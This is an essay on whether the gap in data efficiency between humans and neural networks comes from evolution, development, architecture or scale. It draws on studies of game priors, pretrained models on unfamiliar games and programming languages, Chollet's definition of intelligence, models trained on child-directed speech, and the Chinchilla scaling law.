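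The dates support him. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. At Worden's rate of one bit per generation, selection could have added 200 bits to the whole genome in that time. At the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues use as an illustration, it could have added 15 kilobytes. For most of those generations, few people could read. Electronic computers have existed for only about three generations, so nobody inherits a prior for programming. Language is much older, and selection may well have acted on it.

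Sutskever's argument rules out an inherited ability specific to programming, but a better general way of learning would also be inherited. He suspects that evolution built in emotions that work as a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A learner driver can feel that a turn went badly without a teacher pointing it out. Sutskever also recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks. A signal like this could help people learn any new skill, including ones their ancestors never needed.

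### Old circuits and human-made subjects

A new skill can use old brain circuits. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this neuronal recycling, and his main example is reading. Much the same small area in the left visual cortex responds strongly to written words in readers of very different scripts. It lies among areas that respond to faces and objects, and in people who never learned to read, it responds more to faces and objects. Children often write letters back to front at first, perhaps because the older system for recognising objects treats mirror images as the same object. On this account, a child who learns to read adapts an object recogniser that evolution and several years of looking have already prepared.

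The recycling explanation is convincing for reading, which depends on telling small shapes apart, but it is harder to apply to programming. When Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned programmers' brains in 2020, they found that reading code mainly engaged a network of regions that is active in many kinds of demanding tasks. If the recycled circuit helps with almost any difficult task, recycling is hard to distinguish from the general learning ability that Sutskever has in mind.

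The subjects themselves may also suit human learners. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in 2008 that languages adapted to the brain far more than the brain adapted to language. Children tend not to pass on forms that they find hard to learn, so after many generations a language fits biases that people already had. Mathematical notation and programming languages have a shorter history, but people designed them for other people to use. A child therefore has an advantage over a network in learning a human language, even if no gene is specific to language.

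People also benefit from earlier experience, as the teenage driver does. By the time they learn to program, most have had at least a decade of conversation, puzzles and school.

In the comments on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that stresses such experience, Byrnes agreed that the usual comparison of driving hours is unfair but proposed a harder test. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then get 30 hours in a real car. He argues that no known algorithm would end up driving like a person, since companies would have chosen this route if it worked. The post's author replied with a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns games by planning inside its own model of them, could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving.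 Two years around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is hundreds of times longer than those 30 hours but less than a fifth of an 18-year-old's waking life. The forecast is untested, and the author expects such a program to need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer.

### Taking priors away

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on what they already know. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, and takes a key to a door. They then made versions that hid particular cues but kept the same rules and shortest route. One version replaced the key, spikes and enemy with plain coloured blocks. Each version had 120 players, who got no instructions and could finish the game only once.

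| What the researchers changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures hid which surfaces could be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
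| Objects became plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, players took about eleven times as long to finish the game. This probably understates the difficulty, because many players gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others going. Many of those who finished said they could do it only by memorising the layout.

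The control was a reinforcement learning program with a built-in curiosity reward for reaching situations it could not predict. It played a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their presence or their uses made no significant difference. But when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, the program needed nearly twice as many steps, probably because its convolutional layers are built to treat similar patterns alike.

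The experiment shows that people's learning speed depends heavily on preparation, but they kept a large advantage over the program without much of it. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 inputs with the normal pictures and 6,500 with new textures that hid what things were. The program needed about 4 million either way, so the new textures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. At the same rate of input, 20 minutes on the hardest version of the large game would be around 65,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed on an easier game.

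That remaining advantage could come from better learning, or from priors that the new pictures did not remove. The players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key usually moves a character left, and that games have a goal. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys raised the time to about three minutes, even with all the pictures intact. Dubey and colleagues also made a version that combined the hidden cues with reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard to finish, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. They could not remove everything an adult knows, so the study does not measure how fast a person without priors would learn.

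The game experiment by Dubey and colleagues also doesn't separate inherited priors from learned ones. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but the expectation that distinct objects matter could more plausibly be inherited. Dubey and colleagues point out that the most useful cues in their game are also the ones babies grasp earliest. Babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. But an expectation learned in the first weeks of life would fit this pattern as well as an innate one.

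Strong priors can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and collected almost four times as much as the players did.

### Building priors in

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the reverse and gave a program some of the assumptions that people bring to games. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn entirely in coloured blocks so that pictures gave nothing away. The program, EMPA, works as follows:

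1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions.
2. It considers possible sets of rules, all equally probable at first. Each set specifies how every kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and which kinds must disappear for the player to win or lose. EMPA revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it plays.
3. It explores by planning to make two kinds of object touch if it has never seen them do so.
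4. It simulates possible moves under the most probable rules and chooses those that lead towards winning or towards a useful step on the way.

With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible sets of rules, so identifying one takes about 125 bits of information. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, so a learner could find the rules in that many actions by gaining an average of an eighth of a bit from each. This is possible because the built-in assumptions exclude every game that isn't made up of objects moving and colliding.

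Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency by combining the share of levels a player completed with the number of steps it took. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two-thirds of them. A standard deep learning program that started from scratch was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22.

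The games suited EMPA unusually well, because their designers wrote them in the same rule language it uses for its hypotheses. EMPA also received objects directly, while a network has to find them in the pixels. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less closely.

EMPA also differs from the network in more than its priors. When the researchers replaced its planned exploration with largely random moves, it failed about as often as the network did. EMPA's performance shows that suitable priors, exploration and planning together are enough to learn these games at human speed, but it doesn't show how much the priors alone contribute. For this reason, commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about EMPA's relevance. One cited it as evidence that human efficiency comes from priors, and Byrnes objected that results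 from a program without deep learning are not evidence about what deep learning can do.

Tsividis and colleagues attribute the human assumptions to evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much comes from each.

### Pretrained models on unfamiliar games

Several studies from 2026 test pretrained networks on new games, which is closer to the comparison that Sutskever's argument requires. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on twelve games written in EMPA's rule language. Reasoning models are language models that write out their thinking before they answer. They received each screen as text, with objects named by colour, and some general hints about how such games work. Their weights did not change during play.

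On levels they solved, most of the models took about as many steps as people to reach their first win, while networks trained from scratch took orders of magnitude more. But people solved 75 percent of the levels, and the models solved between 11 and 65 percent. The comparison of steps excludes levels that a model never solved, so it leaves out many of the hardest cases. The models also improved less after their first win. On later attempts at the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models between 45 and 88, often because a model repeated its first winning route, including its detours.

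Broad pretraining can evidently replace much of whatever lets people learn a simple game quickly. However, the models' training data probably included a great deal of text about games, and Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for this.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to make such reading less useful by writing 20 text games with hidden rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Models and college students played each game five or ten times, and the models could use information from earlier attempts without changing their weights. The table gives some of the results on a normalised scale. The gain is the average rise in score from one attempt to the next.

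| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.3 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.5 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.8 |

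Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model take actions and keep files. The choice between them matters, since Opus 5's best score in OpenCode was only 74.5.

The best student beat every model on peak score and improved fastest, but this comparison favours people. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, and Li and colleagues picked the best after seeing the scores, whereas each model's results are averaged over three runs. The strongest models learned about as fast as the top few students, so a typical student probably learned more slowly than those models. People did explore more. After a worse attempt, the top three students reached a new best score on the next attempt 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the models and other automated methods.

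Some models also had trouble recognising a familiar rule in new surroundings. When characters and layouts changed between attempts but the rules stayed the same, Claude Sonnet 5's gain per attempt fell from 4.9 to 2.2, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.1 to 3.5.

The best-known test of this kind is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of visual games without instructions. Each level's score is the square of the ratio of a human baseline's actions to the model's, so a model that takes 100 actions when the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent. The leading models scored below 1 percent when the test appeared in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If it lost points evenly across levels on the standard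 setup, it took about 20 percent more actions than the human baseline. Its developers may have trained it on similar games in the meantime, so the score does not show how quickly it would learn something unfamiliar.

Part of the models' early difficulty with ARC-AGI-3 may have come from the pictures. *DiG-bench* (2026) uses text games that imitate the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from early 2026, cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. People may have done better on the original games because they see well, the kind of ability Sutskever is willing to credit to evolution.

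A high score during practice can also hide weak learning. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models from 2025. GPT-5 did better than people while it was learning, but its score dropped significantly on the test afterwards. Most of the models scored lower than people on that test.

### How much data does one more skill take?

Patel's second reply to people who count evolution as pretraining was that even a pretrained network needs more teaching than an educated person to learn a new skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he says that a model, unlike a programmer, needs a hundred professors to learn another language.

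His evidence is that AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, marking schemes and explanations, even for tasks such as tidying up a Word document. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each exercise hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do it once or twice. Sutskever similarly compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100 hours, and thinks current models resemble the first.

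How much companies spend on data is weak evidence of how little a model needs. Companies want a model that is reliable for millions of users, so extra examples are worth buying as long as they bring some improvement. Patel himself notes that a company can spread the expense over billions of sessions. This spending is also for training that changes the model's weights, which is only one way a model can learn.

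The LessWrong post claims the opposite, that a leading model will often learn a new notation from one example, or an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. It gives no measurements either, but two studies from 2026 come close to testing Patel's example.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in 2024 and for which little public code exists. The models were given the official documentation, could run code to see whether it worked, and had up to 15 turns for each of 155 problems.

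| Model | Solved without help | Solved with documentation and test runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 82% |

A smaller model with further training on Cangjie code solved 35 percent. For these problems, then, a manual and a way to test code were enough, without professors. The models had an advantage, though, because Cangjie seems to resemble languages they had already learned. Even without the documentation, they repaired more than half of a set of faulty Cangjie programs.

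*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests language models on programming languages that resemble almost nothing else. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a strip of memory and change its contents, and Whitespace ignores every character except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In five such unusual languages, with full documentation, no model solved more than about 11 percent, even when it could see the results of its code and try again. Three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier study in which examples raised accuracy from 17 to 31 percent in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

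The models learned quickly when a new language was close to what they knew and hardly at all when it was not. This could be a weakness of networks, but people may show the same pattern. The inventors of the less familiar languages made them awkward on purpose, and a programmer who can learn Cangjie in a week might struggle with Brainfuck for much longer. To test Patel's claim, researchers would have to give programmers and models the same manual, problems and amount of practice. The models in both studies are older than the strongest ones in *Learn2Play Bench*.

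A programmer who learned Cangjie last month still knows much of it. Even when a model learns quickly from a manual, its weights don't change, so it has to read the manual again later or keep notes. Notes can work well. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 improved faster when given complete records of its earlier attempts than when given lessons drawn from them, because a mistaken lesson could stop it from trying something that would have worked. Patel's reply is therefore most plausible for skills that a model has to store in its weights, since the hundreds of experts and thousands of attempts are used to put skills there.

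## What should a fair comparison hold equal?

A programmer and a model may learn a programming language from the same manual, but they start with very different preparation, which a count of lessons leaves out. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet took preparation into account by defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from what it has seen. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, still uses this definition. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it with unlimited data or built-in knowledge.

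### Counting what a learner starts with

For each task, Chollet's formula divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of the learner's priors and experience. Priors are the amount of information the learner has at the start that helps solve the task, and experience is the amount of new helpful information it receives along the way. The overall score averages this ratio over many tasks.

In the earlier example of finding one rule among 2<sup>20</sup>, a learner that starts with nothing needs 20 bits from its examples, while one that inherits 15 bits needs only 5. Both use 20 bits in total, so they score the same under the formula, although the second learner needs far fewer examples. A learner that starts with nothing and absorbs only half the information in each example has to receive 40 bits, so it scores half as much.

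The objection from evolution depends on this distinction. Children might score no higher than a network if they need little data only because they inherit a lot of relevant information, but they would score higher if they also get more out of each sentence.

Nobody can do the calculation, because Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, which no general method can compute. The size of the genome sets an upper limit on a newborn's priors, but we can't tell from it how many of those bits help with driving or grammar.

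Chollet's practical solution was to hold priors equal instead of measuring them. Each puzzle in his original test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), has a few pairs of coloured grids that show a pattern before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to require only the sort of core knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and simple geometry that Spelke attributes to infants. Knowing English or history should not help.

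### Do the puzzles favour human vision?

Many of the rules in ARC puzzles involve reflection, symmetry or falling objects. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) argues that people solve such puzzles partly by analogy with what they have seen of the physical world. Most earlier AI systems received the grids as text. When a grid 30 cells wide is written row by row, two cells that touch vertically are 30 symbols apart.

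Hu and colleagues treated the ARC puzzles as images and trained a small network of 18 million weights on ARC data alone. They then measured how much each built-in visual assumption contributed.

| Assumptions built into the network | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None of those below | 26.8% |
| Cells have positions in two dimensions | 43.0% |
| Neighbouring cells belong together in small patches | 45.4% |
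| A pattern can appear anywhere | 48.3% |
| A pattern can appear at any size | 54.5% |

Combining this network with another raised the score to 60.4 percent, about the same as the average person's 60.2 percent, though the best human result is 98 percent. More than half of the single network's score came from assumptions that any sighted person brings to the puzzles.

ARC therefore holds priors equal only if the machine already has the core knowledge that people have. People get this knowledge from evolution and infancy, while an engineer has to build it in or find data from which the machine can learn it. A low score could mean that a system learns badly or that it lacks this knowledge.

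The experiment was unequal in other ways too. The 400 training puzzles come with two to four examples each, but a program supplied another 1,000 per puzzle, or about 400,000 in total. The network also trained for about 70 seconds on each new puzzle, using flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of that puzzle's examples. A vote over its predictions for 510 views of the grid then decided its answer.

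### Fair tests for different kinds of learner

A comparison can also be unfair because of the test. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines as they do to infants and animals. A baby who keeps dropping a toy may know that things fall but have poor control of its hands. When researchers instead show babies an object that floats without support, the babies stare at it for longer.

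A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. That is much better evidence that chimpanzees and children differ in their ability to learn language than his failure to speak English would have been.

Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair", and gives a case for each:

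- **Limit the machine like a person.** Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, though people notice nothing. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
- **Limit the person like the machine.** Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or bagels. They have to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar list tend to agree with them more often than chance would predict.
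- **Give each a suitable version of the task.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to fail gradually, but only because researchers had chosen the patches for people. With patches chosen for networks, they failed suddenly too.

Even with all these precautions, nine convolutional networks were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks, so human schooling doesn't explain the difference. The result applies only to those networks, however, and Firestone notes that a design that separates objects may help.

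*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. A fair comparison also needs a realistic view of human ability. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls the habit of judging others against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation", and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this habit distorts comparisons with neural networks. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) describe a likely example in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* Critics had asked models whether a sentence made entirely of forms of the invented word "glart" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were not sure of the answer themselves.

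Huber (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, followed people and deep networks through the same learning task and found that the networks were about as data-efficient as people. But the networks first learned things specific to their training examples and only later could apply what they had learned to new examples, whereas people generalised from the start.

Fair test conditions can show that two learners differ, but not whether the difference comes from evolution, childhood or the way they learn. What we can attribute the difference to depends on where the comparison starts.

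### Four comparisons

Much of the disagreement about efficiency comes from people choosing different starting points. The table lists four pairings.

| Pairing | What it holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn and random network | Neither has any experience, and both then get the same input | How much more does a child gain from its inheritance than a network gains from its design? |
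| Newborn and pretrained model | Each has had its preparation, if evolution counts as pretraining | Did evolution supply what pretraining supplies? |
| Educated adult and pretrained model | Both have broad knowledge, and both get the same lessons | How much data does one more skill take? |
| Evolution plus a lifetime, and all the research, design and training behind a model | Neither side leaves anything out | How much searching and learning did it take to produce the skill from nothing? |

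Learning a new programming language shows how much the choice of what to hold equal matters. Suppose an experienced programmer and a pretrained model can both learn the language from a manual and exercises totalling 100,000 words.

**Newborn and random network.** This pairing starts the count at birth for the person and at random weights for the model. The programmer has taken in 200.1 million words, by Patel's estimate plus the manual, and the model about ten trillion, so the person has learned from 50,000 times fewer words. But the two received different input and learned different things, since the model also learned law and chemistry. A proper experiment would give an untrained network everything one child sees, hears and reads up to the age of 20, then the manual, and compare the two on the same problems. Researchers have done something like this with chicks, by training networks on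 the views from a chick's chamber, but nobody has recorded a whole human childhood to train a network on.

**Newborn and pretrained model.** This comparison counts the person's words from birth and the model's from the end of pretraining. The person needed 200.1 million words and the model 100,000, a ratio of about 2,000 to 1. The ratio is meaningless because the model learned English and some Python in pretraining, while evolution taught the child neither. The pairing is more useful for comparing what each can do at its starting point. A pretrained model can already write code, while a newborn prefers to look at faces and may have a rough sense of number.

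**Educated adult and pretrained model.** Both counts start with the manual, and the ratio is one to one because the example assumed it. A real experiment would measure it. It would give programmers and models the same manual, problems and chances to run their code, in a programming language new to both but about equally close to languages they already know. They should take the test again a month later without the manual, since a model that only read it would have stored nothing in its weights. The study of Cangjie ran the model's half of such an experiment. Even a complete version would not show whether an adult's advantage came from evolution or from school. Removing familiar cues, as researchers did with video games, is one way to begin to separate the two.

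A comparison could count everything that produced each learner, though the total could not be a word count. It would include the lives of all the person's ancestors and, for the model, decades of research, many failed designs and all the text it was trained on. But the researchers and writers evolved too, so human evolution is also part of the model's history, and the model's total can hardly be smaller than the person's. This comparison could matter to someone who wants to know how hard it would be to produce the same skill with no human help. It is almost no help to a developer who wants to know how many examples a learner needs.

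Patel compares a newborn with a randomly initialized network to get his ratio of nearly a million, but he compares an adult with a pretrained model when he discusses learning another programming language. The objection that evolution counts as pretraining applies to the first comparison but hardly to the second, because a pretrained model has also been prepared.

### What a network inherits

If evolution counts as part of a child's training, the work that went into designing a network should count as part of the network's. Hu and colleagues trained their ARC network from scratch, but they had already decided how it would represent space, and that decision doubled its score. They also report the effect of each design decision on the same puzzles they used for the final score, so information about those puzzles may have influenced the design.

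Such decisions can substitute for a very large amount of data. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (Li, 2024) trained a standard vision transformer separately on individual ARC tasks. The model failed on most of them even with a million examples per task, but did much better once its design included suitable assumptions about space and objects. Describing those assumptions would take very little information, as would encoding a useful bias in a genome.

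The choice of objective can have a similar effect. Futrell and Mahowald describe networks trained to turn English statements into questions. With one objective, the networks learned a rule based on word order. In a later study, networks with the same training data but a more realistic objective learned the correct rule, which depends on sentence structure.

Even an untrained language model is far from neutral. Futrell and Mahowald write that large networks have many soft biases, which make some solutions easier to learn without ruling out others. One is a bias toward relations between nearby words. In a study that Mahowald co-wrote, GPT-2 models learned English more easily than any of the "impossible" languages the researchers had made by altering it. Researchers selected transformers over several years and a great many experiments because they worked well on text, so it is not surprising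 that their biases suit language.

This doesn't make the two inheritances equal. The amount of trial and error behind a design is a poor guide to how much the design helps, just as the number of ancestors is a poor guide to how much a genome contains. But a comparison treats the child and the network alike if it includes both the child's inherited brain and the network's architecture, or if it somehow removes both, whereas removing only one favours the learner that keeps its inheritance.

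The text a model is trained on also comes from evolved minds. Writers choose words and topics that interest people, and explain things in an order that people can follow. A child gets the same benefit from the speech of parents and teachers, so the benefit favours neither side when both get the same words, but it favours the model when the model gets a library and the child gets conversation at home.

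### Giving models a child's input

*Baby Scale*, by a Stanford group that includes Frank, comes close to comparing a newborn with a random network on language learning. The group used video recorded from the child's point of view in 20 English-speaking families, with children aged 6 to 36 months. Software transcribed the speech, and the group trained some models on a single family's transcripts and others on transcripts from several families. Together, the families supplied 2.8 million tokens.

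The tests used only words that occurred somewhere in the transcripts. The table gives the range across four models.

| Test | Trained on one family (average) | Trained on all 20 families | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair | 55–58% | 63–67% | 50% |
| Judging whether a new kind of thing shares its category's properties | 50% | 50–51% | 50% |
| Telling plausible situations from implausible ones | 50% | 50% | 50% |
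| Agreement with people on which words are similar in meaning (1 is perfect) | 0.03–0.05 | 0.09–0.17 | 0 |

So the models learned some grammar from a very small amount of speech, but little about meaning and nothing measurable about how the world works. When the researchers used 10 to 200 million tokens of dialogue written by GPT-4, scores rose steadily on all four tests. These dialogues may cover a wider range of subjects than talk at home. They also contain knowledge that GPT-4 got from its own enormous training set, so a model trained on them is no longer learning from a child's input.

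The models' weak results on world knowledge do not show that children must be born with that knowledge. Parents rarely explain that a cup falls when you let go, because the child can see it happen. The models had only the words, so the child's advantage could come from its senses, from inheritance or from both. The models also had much less speech than a child hears. Frank's upper bound for a three-year-old is 30 to 40 million words, more than ten times the total from all the families.

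Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families had scores that differed by several points. Better scores were associated with features such as the variety of sentence patterns and how predictably words followed one another. Word count is therefore an incomplete measure of input even among children, so a comparison of children and neural networks that matches only word count may not be fair.

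One of the two designs in the study, GPT-BERT, had done well in BabyLM, a competition to train models on 10 or 100 million words, so it had in effect been selected for learning from little data. But when trained on all the families' speech, the larger versions of GPT-BERT and the much older GPT-2 both scored 67 percent on grammar. An advantage found with one amount of data may not carry over to a smaller amount.

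### An advantage that grows with age

A fixed amount of input can also be worth more to an older child than to a younger one. In Frank's model of early vocabulary, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to the power κ, where κ was at least 10.6 for children and about 1 for language models. At a steady rate of listening, a word heard at 24 months then adds about 780 times as much to those odds as one heard at 12 months:

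$$\frac{24^{\,10.6-1}}{12^{\,10.6-1}} = 2^{9.6} \approx 780$$

At κ = 1 it would add exactly as much.

Frank tested the language models in two ways. He followed single models through repeated passes over the same speech to children, and he trained separate models on increasingly large samples, from half a million words up to 24 million, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Neither test showed any acceleration. He also measured the share of the remaining error that a learner removes for a given proportional increase in data. This share stayed constant in the models and increased in the children.

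The vocabulary model separates a child's general efficiency from their acceleration, κ. If evolution had supplied only a fixed advantage, such as a learning rule that got ten times as much from every sentence, children would be ahead from the beginning, but κ would still be 1. A κ above 10 means something about the child changes between the first year and the third. At least part of the human advantage on vocabulary therefore seems to develop after birth.

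It could still be inherited if it comes from the maturing of memory and processing speed. Even if it comes from learning to learn, children may have inherited the ability to use old knowledge to learn new things.

Other causes have little to do with how the brain learns. Older children take part in richer conversations, and they can ask about things they want to know and get explanations. Simple changes in what parents say are a less likely cause, because parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level, and putting training text in order of age or difficulty hasn't improved language models. Part of the acceleration may come from the measurements. Parents reported which words their children said, and a two-year-old is better than a one-year-old at pronouncing words, which a language model never has to do.

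The models may also have been too small and trained too little for their learning to speed up. Large language models can pick up a new word from a few uses in a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on far more data than any child receives. Researchers could test whether maturation or accumulated knowledge matters more by studying children who begin a second language at different ages, or by training networks whose memory improves on a fixed schedule while their input stays the same.

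## Does the gap still point to a missing ingredient?

Networks given the input that young learners get come close to chicks at recognising objects and to children at learning words from sound. A gap remains for grammar and for skills that a learner has to retain. Researchers who agree this gap is real still disagree about whether current AI lacks something and, if so, what.

### Structure or a learning algorithm?

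Zador thinks AI lacks innate structure. When he wrote in 2019, many AI researchers hoped that a powerful, undiscovered algorithm would explain how children learn so fast. Labelled examples clearly could not explain this speed. Developers had used more than 10 million question-and-answer pairs to train one system to answer questions about pictures. A child who asked a question every second, sixteen hours a day, would need almost six months to get that many. An algorithm that learned from unlabelled sights and sounds would avoid this difficulty, but it would not explain how a spider can hunt from birth. Zador concluded that the missing ingredient is mostly wiring that the genome specifies, and he advised AI researchers to search for better architectures.

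Zador's examples are most convincing for animals that learn little. People also learn to program, and nobody inherits wiring for that. For the cortex, he relies on the idea that one basic circuit, repeated with small variations, handles many different tasks. A rule for building a circuit that can learn almost anything is hard to distinguish from a learning algorithm, so on human learning he is closer to the people he criticises than he seems. His claim that only a machine structured like a brain could match human abilities now looks too strong, because transformers can hold conversations and write software despite having little in common with cortex. But they needed trillions of words to learn to do this, so their success is not evidence against his explanation of why animals need so little data.

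Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom and doom 1* that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. If one of these theories were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks and invents things, but the existing simulations are toys. Byrnes also supports his claim with a proposed driving test that holds the data equal, with eighteen years of varied experience followed by 30 hours in a car.

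Some readers doubted that the algorithm would be so different. One pointed out that several newer designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these designs may share a limit because they share an approach. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives a related reason for doubt. Since 1949, researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, and none has clearly outperformed backpropagation, the method networks use to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. This makes it less likely that neurons use a better rule, but it is weaker evidence about the brain's architecture, which researchers have explored much less.

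Byrnes also mentions children who grow up without a grammatical language and create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that a language model trained on no grammatical text would not do this. A commenter cited a 2017 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel in which simulated agents in a shared environment began to use symbols with consistent meanings, although their system was much simpler than a sign language. The children are a striking case of learning from little data, but they don't show that people have a better general algorithm, because an inherited prior for grammar could also explain what they did.

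### Is the brain just bigger?

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given prediction error. *The data black hole at the center of AI* compares roughly 100 trillion synapses in a brain with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. To show that size cannot explain the gap, Patel uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It gives a language model's prediction error as

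$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. A larger network has a smaller second term, and more data shrinks the third.

If a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between network size and data, the size term in the error is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error. It would therefore need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5). Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve. A comment under *Scaling hypothesis 2*, a LessWrong post on whether people simply have more parameters, compares the same tenfold saving with a gap of three to six orders of magnitude.

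The tenfold limit applies only to networks with that balance of size and data. Developers often train a small network on much more data because small networks are cheaper to run. Pythia-160m, the model in the earlier comparison of grammar learning, has 160 million weights and needed 300 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large network could match its prediction error with about 3 billion tokens, or 100 times fewer. If grammar improved in step with prediction error, a larger network alone could reduce the gap in that comparison from 1,000–10,000 times to 10–100 times.

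*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (Samuel Knoche, June 2026) argues that network size matters most for self-driving cars. The computer in a Tesla has 16 GB of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights of 4 bits each. That is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses, so Tesla may have to compensate with more driving data. This explanation assumes that a weight does about as much as a synapse, which nobody has established.

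Readers of Dwarkesh Patel's essay questioned whether prediction error is a good measure of skill. People are much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so equal prediction error does not mean equal skill. A small drop in error might also bring a large gain in ability. Both objections apply to the calculation for Pythia too.

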